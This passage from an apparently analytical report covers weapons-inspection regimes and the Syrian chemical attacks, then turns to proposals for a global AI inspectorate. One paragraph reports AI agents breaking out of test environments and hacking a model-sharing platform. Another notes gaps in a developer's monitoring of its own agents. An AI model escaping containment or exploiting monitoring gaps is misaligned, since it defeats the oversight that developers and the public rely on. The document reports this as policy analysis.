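The cylinder's chain of custody was weak for the first six months after the attack. A chain of custody records everyone who has held a piece of evidence, so that nobody can swap it or tamper with it unnoticed. Other people held the cylinder until the Fact-Finding Mission received it in April 2017, and the OPCW has stored it ever since. For those six months, the team had to rely on witnesses, on videos whose location and date it could check, and on the condition of the metal.

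The team names an attacker when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the attacker was responsible, the standard UN commissions of inquiry also use. The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires reasonable grounds for an arrest warrant but proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The team is not a court, and in the public version of the Kafr Zeita report it blacked out the name of the colonel whose unit controlled the helicopter.

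### Five reports, seven attacks

| Report | Attack | Weapon | People harmed | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin bomb from a plane | At least 16 affected | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | At least 30 affected | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin bomb from a plane | At least 60 affected | Syrian air force |
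| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | At least 12 affected | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Two chlorine cylinders from at least one helicopter | 43 killed, dozens affected | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard in artillery shells | 11 with symptoms | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine cylinder from a helicopter | 35 injured, dozens affected | Syrian air force |

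For the last of the three Ltamenah attacks, the team named the aircraft type, the brigade, the airbase and the model of bomb, in a passage that Al-Bab (2020) quotes. Investigators combined interviews with flight data. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that they also found a component linking the sarin at Ltamenah to sarin produced by the Syrian government.

Chlorine provides less evidence of who supplied it, because industry uses it everywhere. In the chlorine cases, the team therefore had to concentrate on how the gas arrived. At Saraqib, it concluded that a military helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder at night, and the gas spread over a large area. Syria's foreign ministry dismissed the report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

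At Kafr Zeita, the cylinder struck near two ventilation openings of a cave system, and chlorine sinks into such places because it is heavier than air. This weakens the Assad government's argument that using chemical weapons in an open valley would have been militarily pointless. The team found no concrete information to support the former government's account.

The Marea report is the only one in which the team blamed anyone other than the Syrian government for an attack. The team concluded that the shells came from territory that Islamic State held while it was trying to capture the town.

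Opponents of the team still considered it biased. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) described the team as imposed on the OPCW by Western countries and called its first conclusions "entirely predictable". Western governments did lead the campaign to create it. But the tally also depends on which cases the team examined. It could not take up two Islamic State attacks because the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already reported on them. Most of the team's own cases involved aircraft, and the rebels had no air force.

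### The dispute over Douma

Douma became the most bitterly contested case, partly because the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria over it before inspectors could reach the site. If someone had staged the attack, the three countries had launched their strikes because of a false report.

In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used at Douma. Leaked documents then revealed that two OPCW inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the damage and thought the two cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan had drafted the mission's first report, which included German toxicologists' view that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

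TRANSCEND Media Service's *'Highly Protected'*, which strongly sides with the dissenters, alleges that senior officials tried to replace Whelan's draft with a doctored version, and that Whelan found out at the last minute and stopped them with an email of protest. The final report left out the Germans' opinion and did not mention that the mission had consulted them.

The OPCW brought in outside investigators to examine the leaks, and Fernando Arias, then its Director-General, presented the results in February 2020. The investigators found that Henderson and Whelan had both broken confidentiality rules. According to Arias, Henderson had never been a member of the mission, and Whelan had left the OPCW before most of the analysis took place. Arias stood by the mission's conclusion. The inquiry was about the leaks, so it did not settle the scientific disagreement over how the cylinders arrived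 or what killed the victims.

The Investigation and Identification Team re-examined the case between January 2021 and December 2022. In January 2023 it concluded in its third report (OPCW, 2023) that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had dropped both cylinders on apartment buildings. In one building the gas was so concentrated that it killed people quickly. The team also considered whether someone had staged the attack, but found no concrete information to support this. The critics were not persuaded, and Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, accuses the OPCW of another attempt to cover up the truth.

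The dissenters had a fair complaint about the 2019 report. Experts the mission had consulted doubted that chlorine was the cause, and the mission should have disclosed this and explained why it concluded otherwise. But the staging theory is much harder to believe than the team's account. Someone would have had to kill 43 people, or carry their bodies into a building in a besieged town, and then keep everyone involved quiet for years. After Assad fell, medics from Douma who had publicly denied the attack told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to do so.

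### From a finding to a penalty

The OPCW's Executive Council responded to the first report within months, giving Syria 90 days from 9 July 2020 to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. The decision received 29 votes, one more than it needed.

The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the Ltamenah finding as the Secretariat's first formal charge that a member had used chemical weapons. The team itself claimed only to have established facts. The Council then decided for itself what Syria had to do, although critics of the 2018 vote had feared that the staff would decide the matter for it.

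Syria met none of the three demands, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Its author, Fadel Abdulghany, heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group that describes itself as a source for the team's reports. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and its diplomats could still attend meetings and submit documents. No member had received such a penalty before, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

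The Conference voted 87 to 15 for the suspension, with 34 abstentions. As in 2018, the rule that abstentions do not count helped the proposal. It won 85% of the votes cast, but only 64% counting abstentions, just short of two thirds.

Assad's government still refused to cooperate after the suspension, and kept the investigators out of Syria until it fell. The government had little to lose by refusing, since Syria kept its seat at meetings and Russia could still block any sanctions in the Security Council.

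### Will the evidence reach a courtroom?

The UN body that receives the team's evidence prepares case files but cannot prosecute anyone, and the ICC has no jurisdiction because Syria never joined it. Russia and China vetoed an attempt to refer Syria to the ICC in 2014, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* recounts.

The remaining option is national courts, which in some countries can try foreigners for certain grave crimes committed abroad. In France, Germany and Sweden, these crimes can include the use of chemical weapons. French judges have issued arrest warrants for Assad over sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013, but those attacks fall outside the team's mandate because they took place before the Fact-Finding Mission existed. No court appears to have convicted anyone based on the team's evidence.

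Syria may now hold trials of its own. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) warns prosecutors not to bring chemical weapons charges against a detainee without a specific incident and evidence. The team's reports should help prosecutors identify the incident, since they describe particular attacks and often name the unit and the airbase. But prosecutors would still have to prove what the defendant ordered or did.

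### Syria opens its doors

In February 2025, two months after Assad fled, Arias visited Damascus with a member of the Investigation and Identification Team, the first from the team to enter Syria. President Ahmad al-Sharaa promised the investigators full access. Members of the team returned in June and September, and on the second trip officials gave them documents about the Kafr Zeita attack. Syria had never cooperated with one of the team's investigations until then. Security and logistical problems kept the investigators from visiting Kafr Zeita itself, and they doubted that they would learn much there nine years after the attack.

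Other OPCW staff began looking for weapons that Assad had hidden. His government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW believed there were about 100 more (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The search paused in March 2026, when the OPCW evacuated its staff because of the war in the region. In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions. The next month Syria amended its declaration to add sites, materials and weapons, which confirmed the OPCW's long-standing view that the original was incomplete.

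Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only when the Director-General confirmed that it had done everything the Council had demanded. By late June 2026, according to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved. But the Conference had already got around this condition in November 2025, when it authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". That decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), also rules out treating it as a precedent.

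The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other members co-sponsored. This departure from the original terms was sensible, because the new government had let the inspectors in and could not quickly account for everything its predecessor had hidden. But members judged Syria on its cooperation instead of the completeness of its declaration, and another suspended state could ask for the same treatment, regardless of the text's wording on precedent.

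The physical clean-up has started. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The government also says it has handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, told members in November that there had been "important progress".

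Much work remains in Syria, and the Secretariat has estimated that it will need an extra €12.3 million for it in 2027. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Destroying the weapons could also remove evidence, so Abdulghany wants the OPCW and Syria to record each site and keep samples under a proper chain of custody before anything dangerous is destroyed.

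### Why has nobody used the power outside Syria?

Outside Syria, the OPCW can help identify an attacker only if the state where the attack happened asks, and such help does not appear to have led to a public finding against anyone.

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed a nerve agent of the Novichok type. But only Russia, where the poisoning had happened, could have used the OPCW's offer to identify who was responsible. The Russian government denied that there was any evidence of a crime.

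Ukraine does not face that obstacle, because the attacks it alleges took place on its own territory. It accuses Russian troops of using tear gas and more dangerous chemicals to drive soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denies this and makes similar accusations against Ukraine. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW examined samples from near the front line in 2024 and 2025 and confirmed that they contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the Convention bans as a weapon of war. Its experts were there to give technical assistance and did not try to establish who had used the gas. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the Executive Council to set up an investigation.

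Even if Ukraine formally asked for help in naming an attacker, it could expect visiting experts rather than a permanent team with its own staff and budget. The evidence would also be harder to interpret than in Syria, where investigators could often narrow down the suspects by establishing that a helicopter had dropped the chemical. In Ukraine, both armies fly small drones that can drop gas grenades, tear gas is widely available, and investigators cannot safely examine a trench while the fighting continues.

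## Do these cases show that inspection powers only grow?

The history of the two agencies can suggest that inspection powers only grow. A crisis reveals something the inspectors cannot do, member states give them the power to do it, and they keep that power after the crisis ends. If this were the rule, a government that accepted a modest inspectorate would in effect be accepting a much stronger one later, on terms it had not seen.

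Crises triggered the largest expansions of inspection powers. But states often closed only part of the gap a crisis had exposed, or none of it, and several of the strongest inspection powers have since ended.

### What the crises produced

Iraq's hidden programme led to the Additional Protocol, and chemical attacks in Syria led to the 2018 vote. By contrast, Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, traces the agency's state-level concept to an earlier scheme that the Secretariat promoted from around 2005 as a way to save money on field inspections (interview in Gevorgyan, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026).

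Other crises gave the inspectors no new powers. After North Korea turned them away in 1993, special inspections remained as easy to refuse as before. In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor that the IAEA had known nothing about, and states gave the agency no new rights in response.

Even the Protocol filled only part of the gap. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it requires only export reports on sensitive equipment, with no systematic verification. Its equipment lists also omit dual-use goods and anything specific to building the bomb. These limits reduced the burden on industry and made agreement possible.

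Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted inspectors to have much more power. In *IAEA Safeguards* (2008), he points out that the Protocol still gives them less access than the 1957 Statute describes. He proposed that the Security Council commit in advance to a procedure for any state the Board found in non-compliance. At the agency's request, the Council would order the state to let inspectors question people, read documents and visit more places. These extra rights would end once the agency concluded that the state's declaration was correct and complete. The Council does not appear to have adopted the idea.

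### Powers that ended

Iraq, where inspectors had once had the widest access of all, is the clearest case of states taking back an inspection power. In 1999 the Security Council replaced the Special Commission with UNMOVIC. Between November 2002 and March 2003 UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. Its inspectors left just before the US-led invasion and never returned.

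Iraq's new government asked the Council three times to end the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq team. The Council did so on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, as the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records. Russia abstained, objecting that UNMOVIC had never certified that the work was finished. Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's acting head, told the Council it would have to decide whether to accept a "residue of uncertainty".

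By 2007 the mandates served little purpose, because the government they were meant to disarm had fallen and the inspectors had been unable to do most of their work for four years. Iraq kept its ordinary safeguards duties, and the Council urged it to accept an Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2012. The emergency powers ended, but Iraq came under stronger permanent checks than it had before 1991.

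Other powers ended while inspectors still needed them. Russia's veto closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2017, and Iran has twice withdrawn the access it gave under the Protocol. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the NPT.

Inspectors have also lost access outside the two agencies. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each country inspect the other's forces. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

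A power can also remain in force but have little practical effect. No OPCW member has publicly requested a challenge inspection since 1997, and the IAEA has not demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site since 1993. The IAEA's oldest power, the sweeping right of access in its Statute, had already narrowed in 1971 to visits to agreed points.

### Five ways to gain a power

How easily a power can end depends a great deal on how the inspectors got it.

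| Route | Main example | Who consented | Did parliaments ratify it? | How can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board decision or reinterpretation | IAEA early design reports (1992) and state-level concept (2014) | The Board; for design reports, each state also had to change its working rules | No | The Board can reverse it, or a state can stop complying |
| Optional protocol | Additional Protocol (1997) | The Board approved the model text, then each state chose whether to join | Where national law required it | A state can stop applying it if it has not ratified; otherwise it is bound |
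| Majority vote | OPCW attribution (2018) | 82 states, against the votes of 24, including Syria | No | Another two-thirds vote, or a refusal to fund the work |
| Security Council order | Inspections in Iraq (1991) | The Council; Iraq accepted in order to get a ceasefire | No | A Council vote, or an expiry date |
| Deal with one state | Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran, six powers and the EU | The US Senate did not ratify it as a treaty, and Iran never ratified the Protocol | Either side can walk away |

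The Protocol required the most consent and has probably been the most durable. But its durability may partly reflect which governments joined, since one that expects to want inspectors out later can refuse to ratify, as Iran did.

Board decisions are quicker, but they depend on states to carry them out. As Goldschmidt notes, Iran announced in March 2007 that it would stop following the 1992 rule on submitting designs early. It did the same in 2021. The agency objected but had no way to make Iran send the designs. Goldschmidt also stresses that when the Board asks a state for more openness than its agreements require, the request is not legally binding unless the Security Council backs it.

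The extra access under the 2015 deal lasted about five years. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, cites the American withdrawal as evidence that new political leadership in one major country can badly weaken an international agreement.

Whether a Security Council inspection mandate lasts depends largely on whether it has an expiry date, because a veto preserves whatever would happen if the Council did nothing. The 1991 powers over Iraq had no expiry date, so any permanent member could have kept them in force by vetoing a resolution to end them. The Joint Investigative Mechanism needed regular renewal, so one permanent member could end it by vetoing its renewal.

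The 2018 decision on attribution comes closest to being irreversible. It has no expiry date, and opponents, who began with fewer than a quarter of the votes cast, would need two thirds to repeal it. They have a better chance of blocking its funding, because the OPCW's budget needs two thirds to pass, so more than a third can defeat it. In November 2018, another 23 votes against the budget would have been enough. But that would also have cut off the OPCW's ordinary inspections, which many of the opposing governments wanted to keep.

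### The biological weapons treaty

People study the IAEA and the OPCW partly because they gained new powers, so the two are a poor sample for testing whether inspection powers only grow. A fairer test would include a treaty whose members faced a similar crisis and did not expand inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Members can consult one another about a suspected violation or ask the Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built a huge weapons programme, which defectors exposed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had taken place at Sverdlovsk, the site of an anthrax outbreak in 1979. Iraq also hid a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995.

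The gap was therefore at least as obvious as the one in nuclear safeguards. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations, arguing that no international body could verify the ban. The Clinton administration shared those doubts but thought more openness might still deter violations, and talks on a protocol began in 1995. The chairman's compromise text of April 2001 would have required members to declare their most relevant facilities. It also provided for random visits to check those declarations and investigations of suspected violations, according to NTI, a Washington research group.

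More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks spoke in favour of using that text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected it and said that no changes could save it, and the talks collapsed. At a conference later that year, the United States was the only country that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate, the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

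The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the OPCW's methods could not work for biology. His statement appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), a US government publication. The chemicals needed for chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants, and failing to declare such a plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and the list kept changing.

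Members would therefore have declared an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley also feared that visits would expose trade secrets and American research on defending against biological attack.

The technical argument is serious, and some specialists now doubt that anyone can truly verify the ban. But the argument does not fully rebut the Clinton administration's case, because imperfect inspections can still make cheating riskier. Trade secrets were also a concern in the chemical talks, where negotiators settled on managed access. Mahley thought the equivalent protections in the biological text were inadequate.

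Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without US opposition. Russia at first wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to be able to authorise investigations of suspected violations. It also proposed that a facility count as compliant if it held less than set quantities of dangerous germs, a rule Ward suspects would have protected illegal work. Many developing countries wanted binding promises of aid and proposed that technical assistance visits could displace the random inspections. The talks required consensus, so any of these countries could have blocked an agreement.

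No one can check Ward's prediction, because the American statement ended the bargaining. The speeches in favour of the chairman's draft do not refute the prediction, since a state could support the draft as a basis for negotiation and still demand changes. Both accounts nonetheless undermine the claim that inspection powers only grow, because a few determined governments were enough to keep inspectors from gaining any power even after a major violation had come to light.

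The comparison also helps explain why the nuclear inspectors gained new powers. Rosenthal and colleagues consider American leadership, with support from the highest level of government, essential to the Additional Protocol. They also credit sustained work by the IAEA's leadership and Iraq's inability to influence the talks after its defeat. The negotiators on biological weapons had no such support from Washington in 2001, and some of the states they suspected of cheating took part in the talks. They also could not outvote a holdout, whereas the OPCW's members outvoted Russia in 2018.

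Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention made little progress after 2001. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) reports that no further action had followed by December, and that no specialist expects AI to solve the verification problem by itself. A working group of the convention's members is still discussing verification, among other reforms. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

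### Do the staff or the states decide?

Critics of growing inspectorates often speak of mission creep, in which an organisation takes on tasks its members didn't originally agree to. Whether the term fits depends partly on who drives the growth.

Many political scientists describe the relationship between states and organisations with principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics. A principal hands a task to an agent, as a homeowner does to a builder. The agent usually knows more about the work and may have its own aims, so the principal keeps some control through instructions, reports, money and the choice of who is in charge. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Büthe's review of a book that applies the theory to international bodies, reports that the book's editors define delegation as a "grant of authority" that the principal can revoke. On this view, inspectorates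 grow because states find it useful and stop growing when states no longer do.

Much of the IAEA's history fits the view that states control how far an inspectorate's powers grow. When the Secretariat asked for reports on equipment imports, the Board refused. Brown, in *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’*, argues that the agency became a nuclear authority because states transferred powers to it conditionally. Detailed legal agreements also limit what the staff can do, although the Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that they have considerable autonomy within those limits.

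In *More control-less agency slack?*, Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) challenge the theory's assumption that tighter control always makes an agent less likely to drift from its instructions. They argue that the nature of the agent matters too. Other scholars emphasise that expert staff can influence what governments want. Hans Blix and Ahmet Üzümcü argued publicly for stronger inspectorates before member states created the new powers.

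The theory also works less well when the principals disagree. *Safeguards, Strategic Behavior, and Great Power Competition* (Rotte, Alberty and colleagues) describes the IAEA as both a partly autonomous bureaucracy and an arena in which governments argue over the consequences of breaking the rules. In 2018 the OPCW's staff did what a majority of voting members told them to do, but Russia thought the organisation was exceeding its powers under the treaty. The main conflict was between governments, so it would be misleading to call the OPCW a runaway agent.

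Mission creep is therefore a poor description of the Additional Protocol, which each state could refuse. The term fits the state-level concept better, since the Secretariat used the method before fully explaining it to the Board, though its staff gained no new right of access. Attribution was a new task that some of the Convention's original members had not agreed to. Whether it counts as mission creep depends on how much those members accepted in advance when they gave the Conference power to delegate functions.

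A second charge is that inspectorates have a democratic deficit, meaning that voters and their elected representatives cannot effectively control them. The charge is strongest where their powers grew without parliaments ratifying the change. Parliaments that approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s had no separate vote on whether the OPCW should name attackers. Elected governments were accountable for how their diplomats voted, but that is a weaker check than ratification, and many of the governments voting were not democratic.

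Legislatures have had influence in some cases, and not always in the inspectors' favour. Mahley told the biological weapons negotiators that parts of their text would keep the United States from ratifying it, because ratification needed the Senate's consent. Iran's parliament ordered an end to the extra access that inspectors had under the Protocol, although an unelected council vets the parliament's candidates. More parliamentary control would make inspection powers more legitimate, but it would probably also make them harder to obtain and easier to lose.

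### Spying through the inspectors

The most serious known abuse of an inspectorate came from a powerful member state. During the 1990s the Special Commission relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments, including the United States. Iraq kept hiding weapons, and in TIME's account the inspectors gradually turned from monitoring to spying to find them.

In January 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the Commission's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to the Arms Control Association, that information had reportedly helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic.

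A second operation appears to have had nothing to do with the inspectors' task. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from the Commission's cameras to its Baghdad office. On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported that they had also hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, relates that the Commission reportedly did not know about this. Its current and former heads, Richard Butler and Rolf Ekeus, denied any knowledge of it. A White House spokesman would not discuss that allegation but said everything the United States did was to support the Commission, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

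If the reports are right, the first operation was mission creep, because an inspection body became involved in espionage that its mandate did not mention. In the second, a member state used the inspectors as cover. Principal-agent theory mostly deals with the risk that an agent escapes its principals' control, but here one principal secretly used the agent for its own ends. Stricter oversight by governments might not have helped, since a government was responsible.

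A UN panel recommended later that March that the Commission hire its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing them, and use monitoring only for purposes the Security Council had approved. The panel still wanted a system that was, "if anything, more intrusive". But Iraq was by then refusing to admit any inspectors, and it kept them out until late 2002. The affair had given Iraq a better excuse for refusing them, and Russia was already calling for the Commission to be abolished.

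### How states removed José Bustani

Governments can also control an inspectorate by replacing its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. Members renewed his term by acclamation in 2000, a year early. In March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, accused him of failings that included poor financial management, and asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation.

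The motion received 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the 28 it needed. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. That was 87% of the votes cast, but slightly less than half of the states that voted or abstained. Britain and its partners also called a special session in 2018.

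Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW replied that members had lost confidence in him and that this put the organisation at risk.

In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the Administrative Tribunal found Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It found that the Conference had given "extremely vague" reasons and had dismissed him without a fair procedure before an independent body. It did not need to decide whether the alleged threat was real. The Tribunal reasoned that international officials would be exposed to political pressure if governments could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked. It awarded Bustani the pay he would have received until May 2005,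 plus €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new Director-General.

The judgment gives future directors only limited protection. A court can make an unlawful dismissal expensive, but the government that wanted the director removed may still succeed. An inspector who knows this has a reason to be careful with the states that provide most of the funding.

Funding also limits inspectors in less dramatic ways. The IAEA has some protection because states pay for safeguards through its regular budget, which the Carnegie Endowment links to the states' legal obligations. But governments can still leave a power in place and pay for only a small team to use it, as with attribution at the OPCW.

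### Unequal obligations

The inspectors' powers have also grown much more over some states than others. The Additional Protocol kept much of the NPT's exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States agreed to accept all the model's measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with states without nuclear weapons. Other governments would not have approved the model text unless the nuclear powers had made some commitment of this kind.

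One practical defence of this arrangement is that safeguards exist to detect new weapons programmes. A full set of inspections in Russia would mainly confirm that a country with nuclear weapons has nuclear material, while reports on Russian exports may help inspectors find a hidden plant elsewhere. That explains why the checks differ, but it does not answer Brazil's complaint about slow disarmament.

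The Chemical Weapons Convention is formally more equal because its prohibitions apply to every member, but only Syria is under a standing order for attribution. The OPCW's Conference could issue a similar order about any member by a two-thirds vote, but that majority would be much harder to assemble against a state with many allies and trading partners.

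## What powers are proposed for a global AI authority?

No global body has the right to enter a data centre, examine an AI model or demand a developer's records. The closest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, but only those sold in the EU. Elsewhere, outsiders mostly see what companies choose to show them.

### What exists at the end of 2026

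*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, by Kawamori, describes two new United Nations institutions for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, assesses evidence and published its first report on 1 July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for two days in Geneva later that month. Neither body has the power to carry out inspections.

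In September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts the episode and mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China has launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 signatory countries.

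The main American arrangement is voluntary. In September President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as "focused mainly on self-regulation". Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

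Some companies already give outsiders more access than that. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

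This kind of access let testers from METR and Redwood Research find that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents did not cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. But each company decides whom to admit and what they may see, so a government could hardly rely on such arrangements to check a rival country's developers.

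### The "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI did much to popularise the nuclear comparison. In May 2023 its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like an IAEA, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. The same month the Elders, a group of former leaders then chaired by Mary Robinson, called for "strong international governance" of AI (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*).

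Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a regime to stop advanced AI from spreading, a regime built on verification, and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

The idea drew prominent support in September 2026. Digital Journal published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) on the 16th. The next day, TIME published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), an essay by Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW during the 2018 vote on attribution. They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

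Governments still disagree widely. At the UN General Assembly that month, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. A group of countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The group had 22 members according to Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, and 21 according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), which notes that the United States and China did not take part. Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

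Singapore proposed a middle course, a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions that set safeguards and standards would be useful (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Framework conventions usually start with general duties and leave the details to later agreements, so governments could sign one before agreeing on what inspectors may do.

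On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to create a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year. A UN vote two days later suggests that this will be hard. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected. Although the resolution created no inspectors, it won only 58% of the votes for and against, less than the two thirds that the OPCW's Conference would have required.

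### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers human extinction a serious risk of advanced AI. They want to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, so their draft gives inspectors far more power than a treaty that only regulated AI would need.

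The draft limits training, the process that produces a model or changes it. It measures training by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations involved, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Compute used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
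| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

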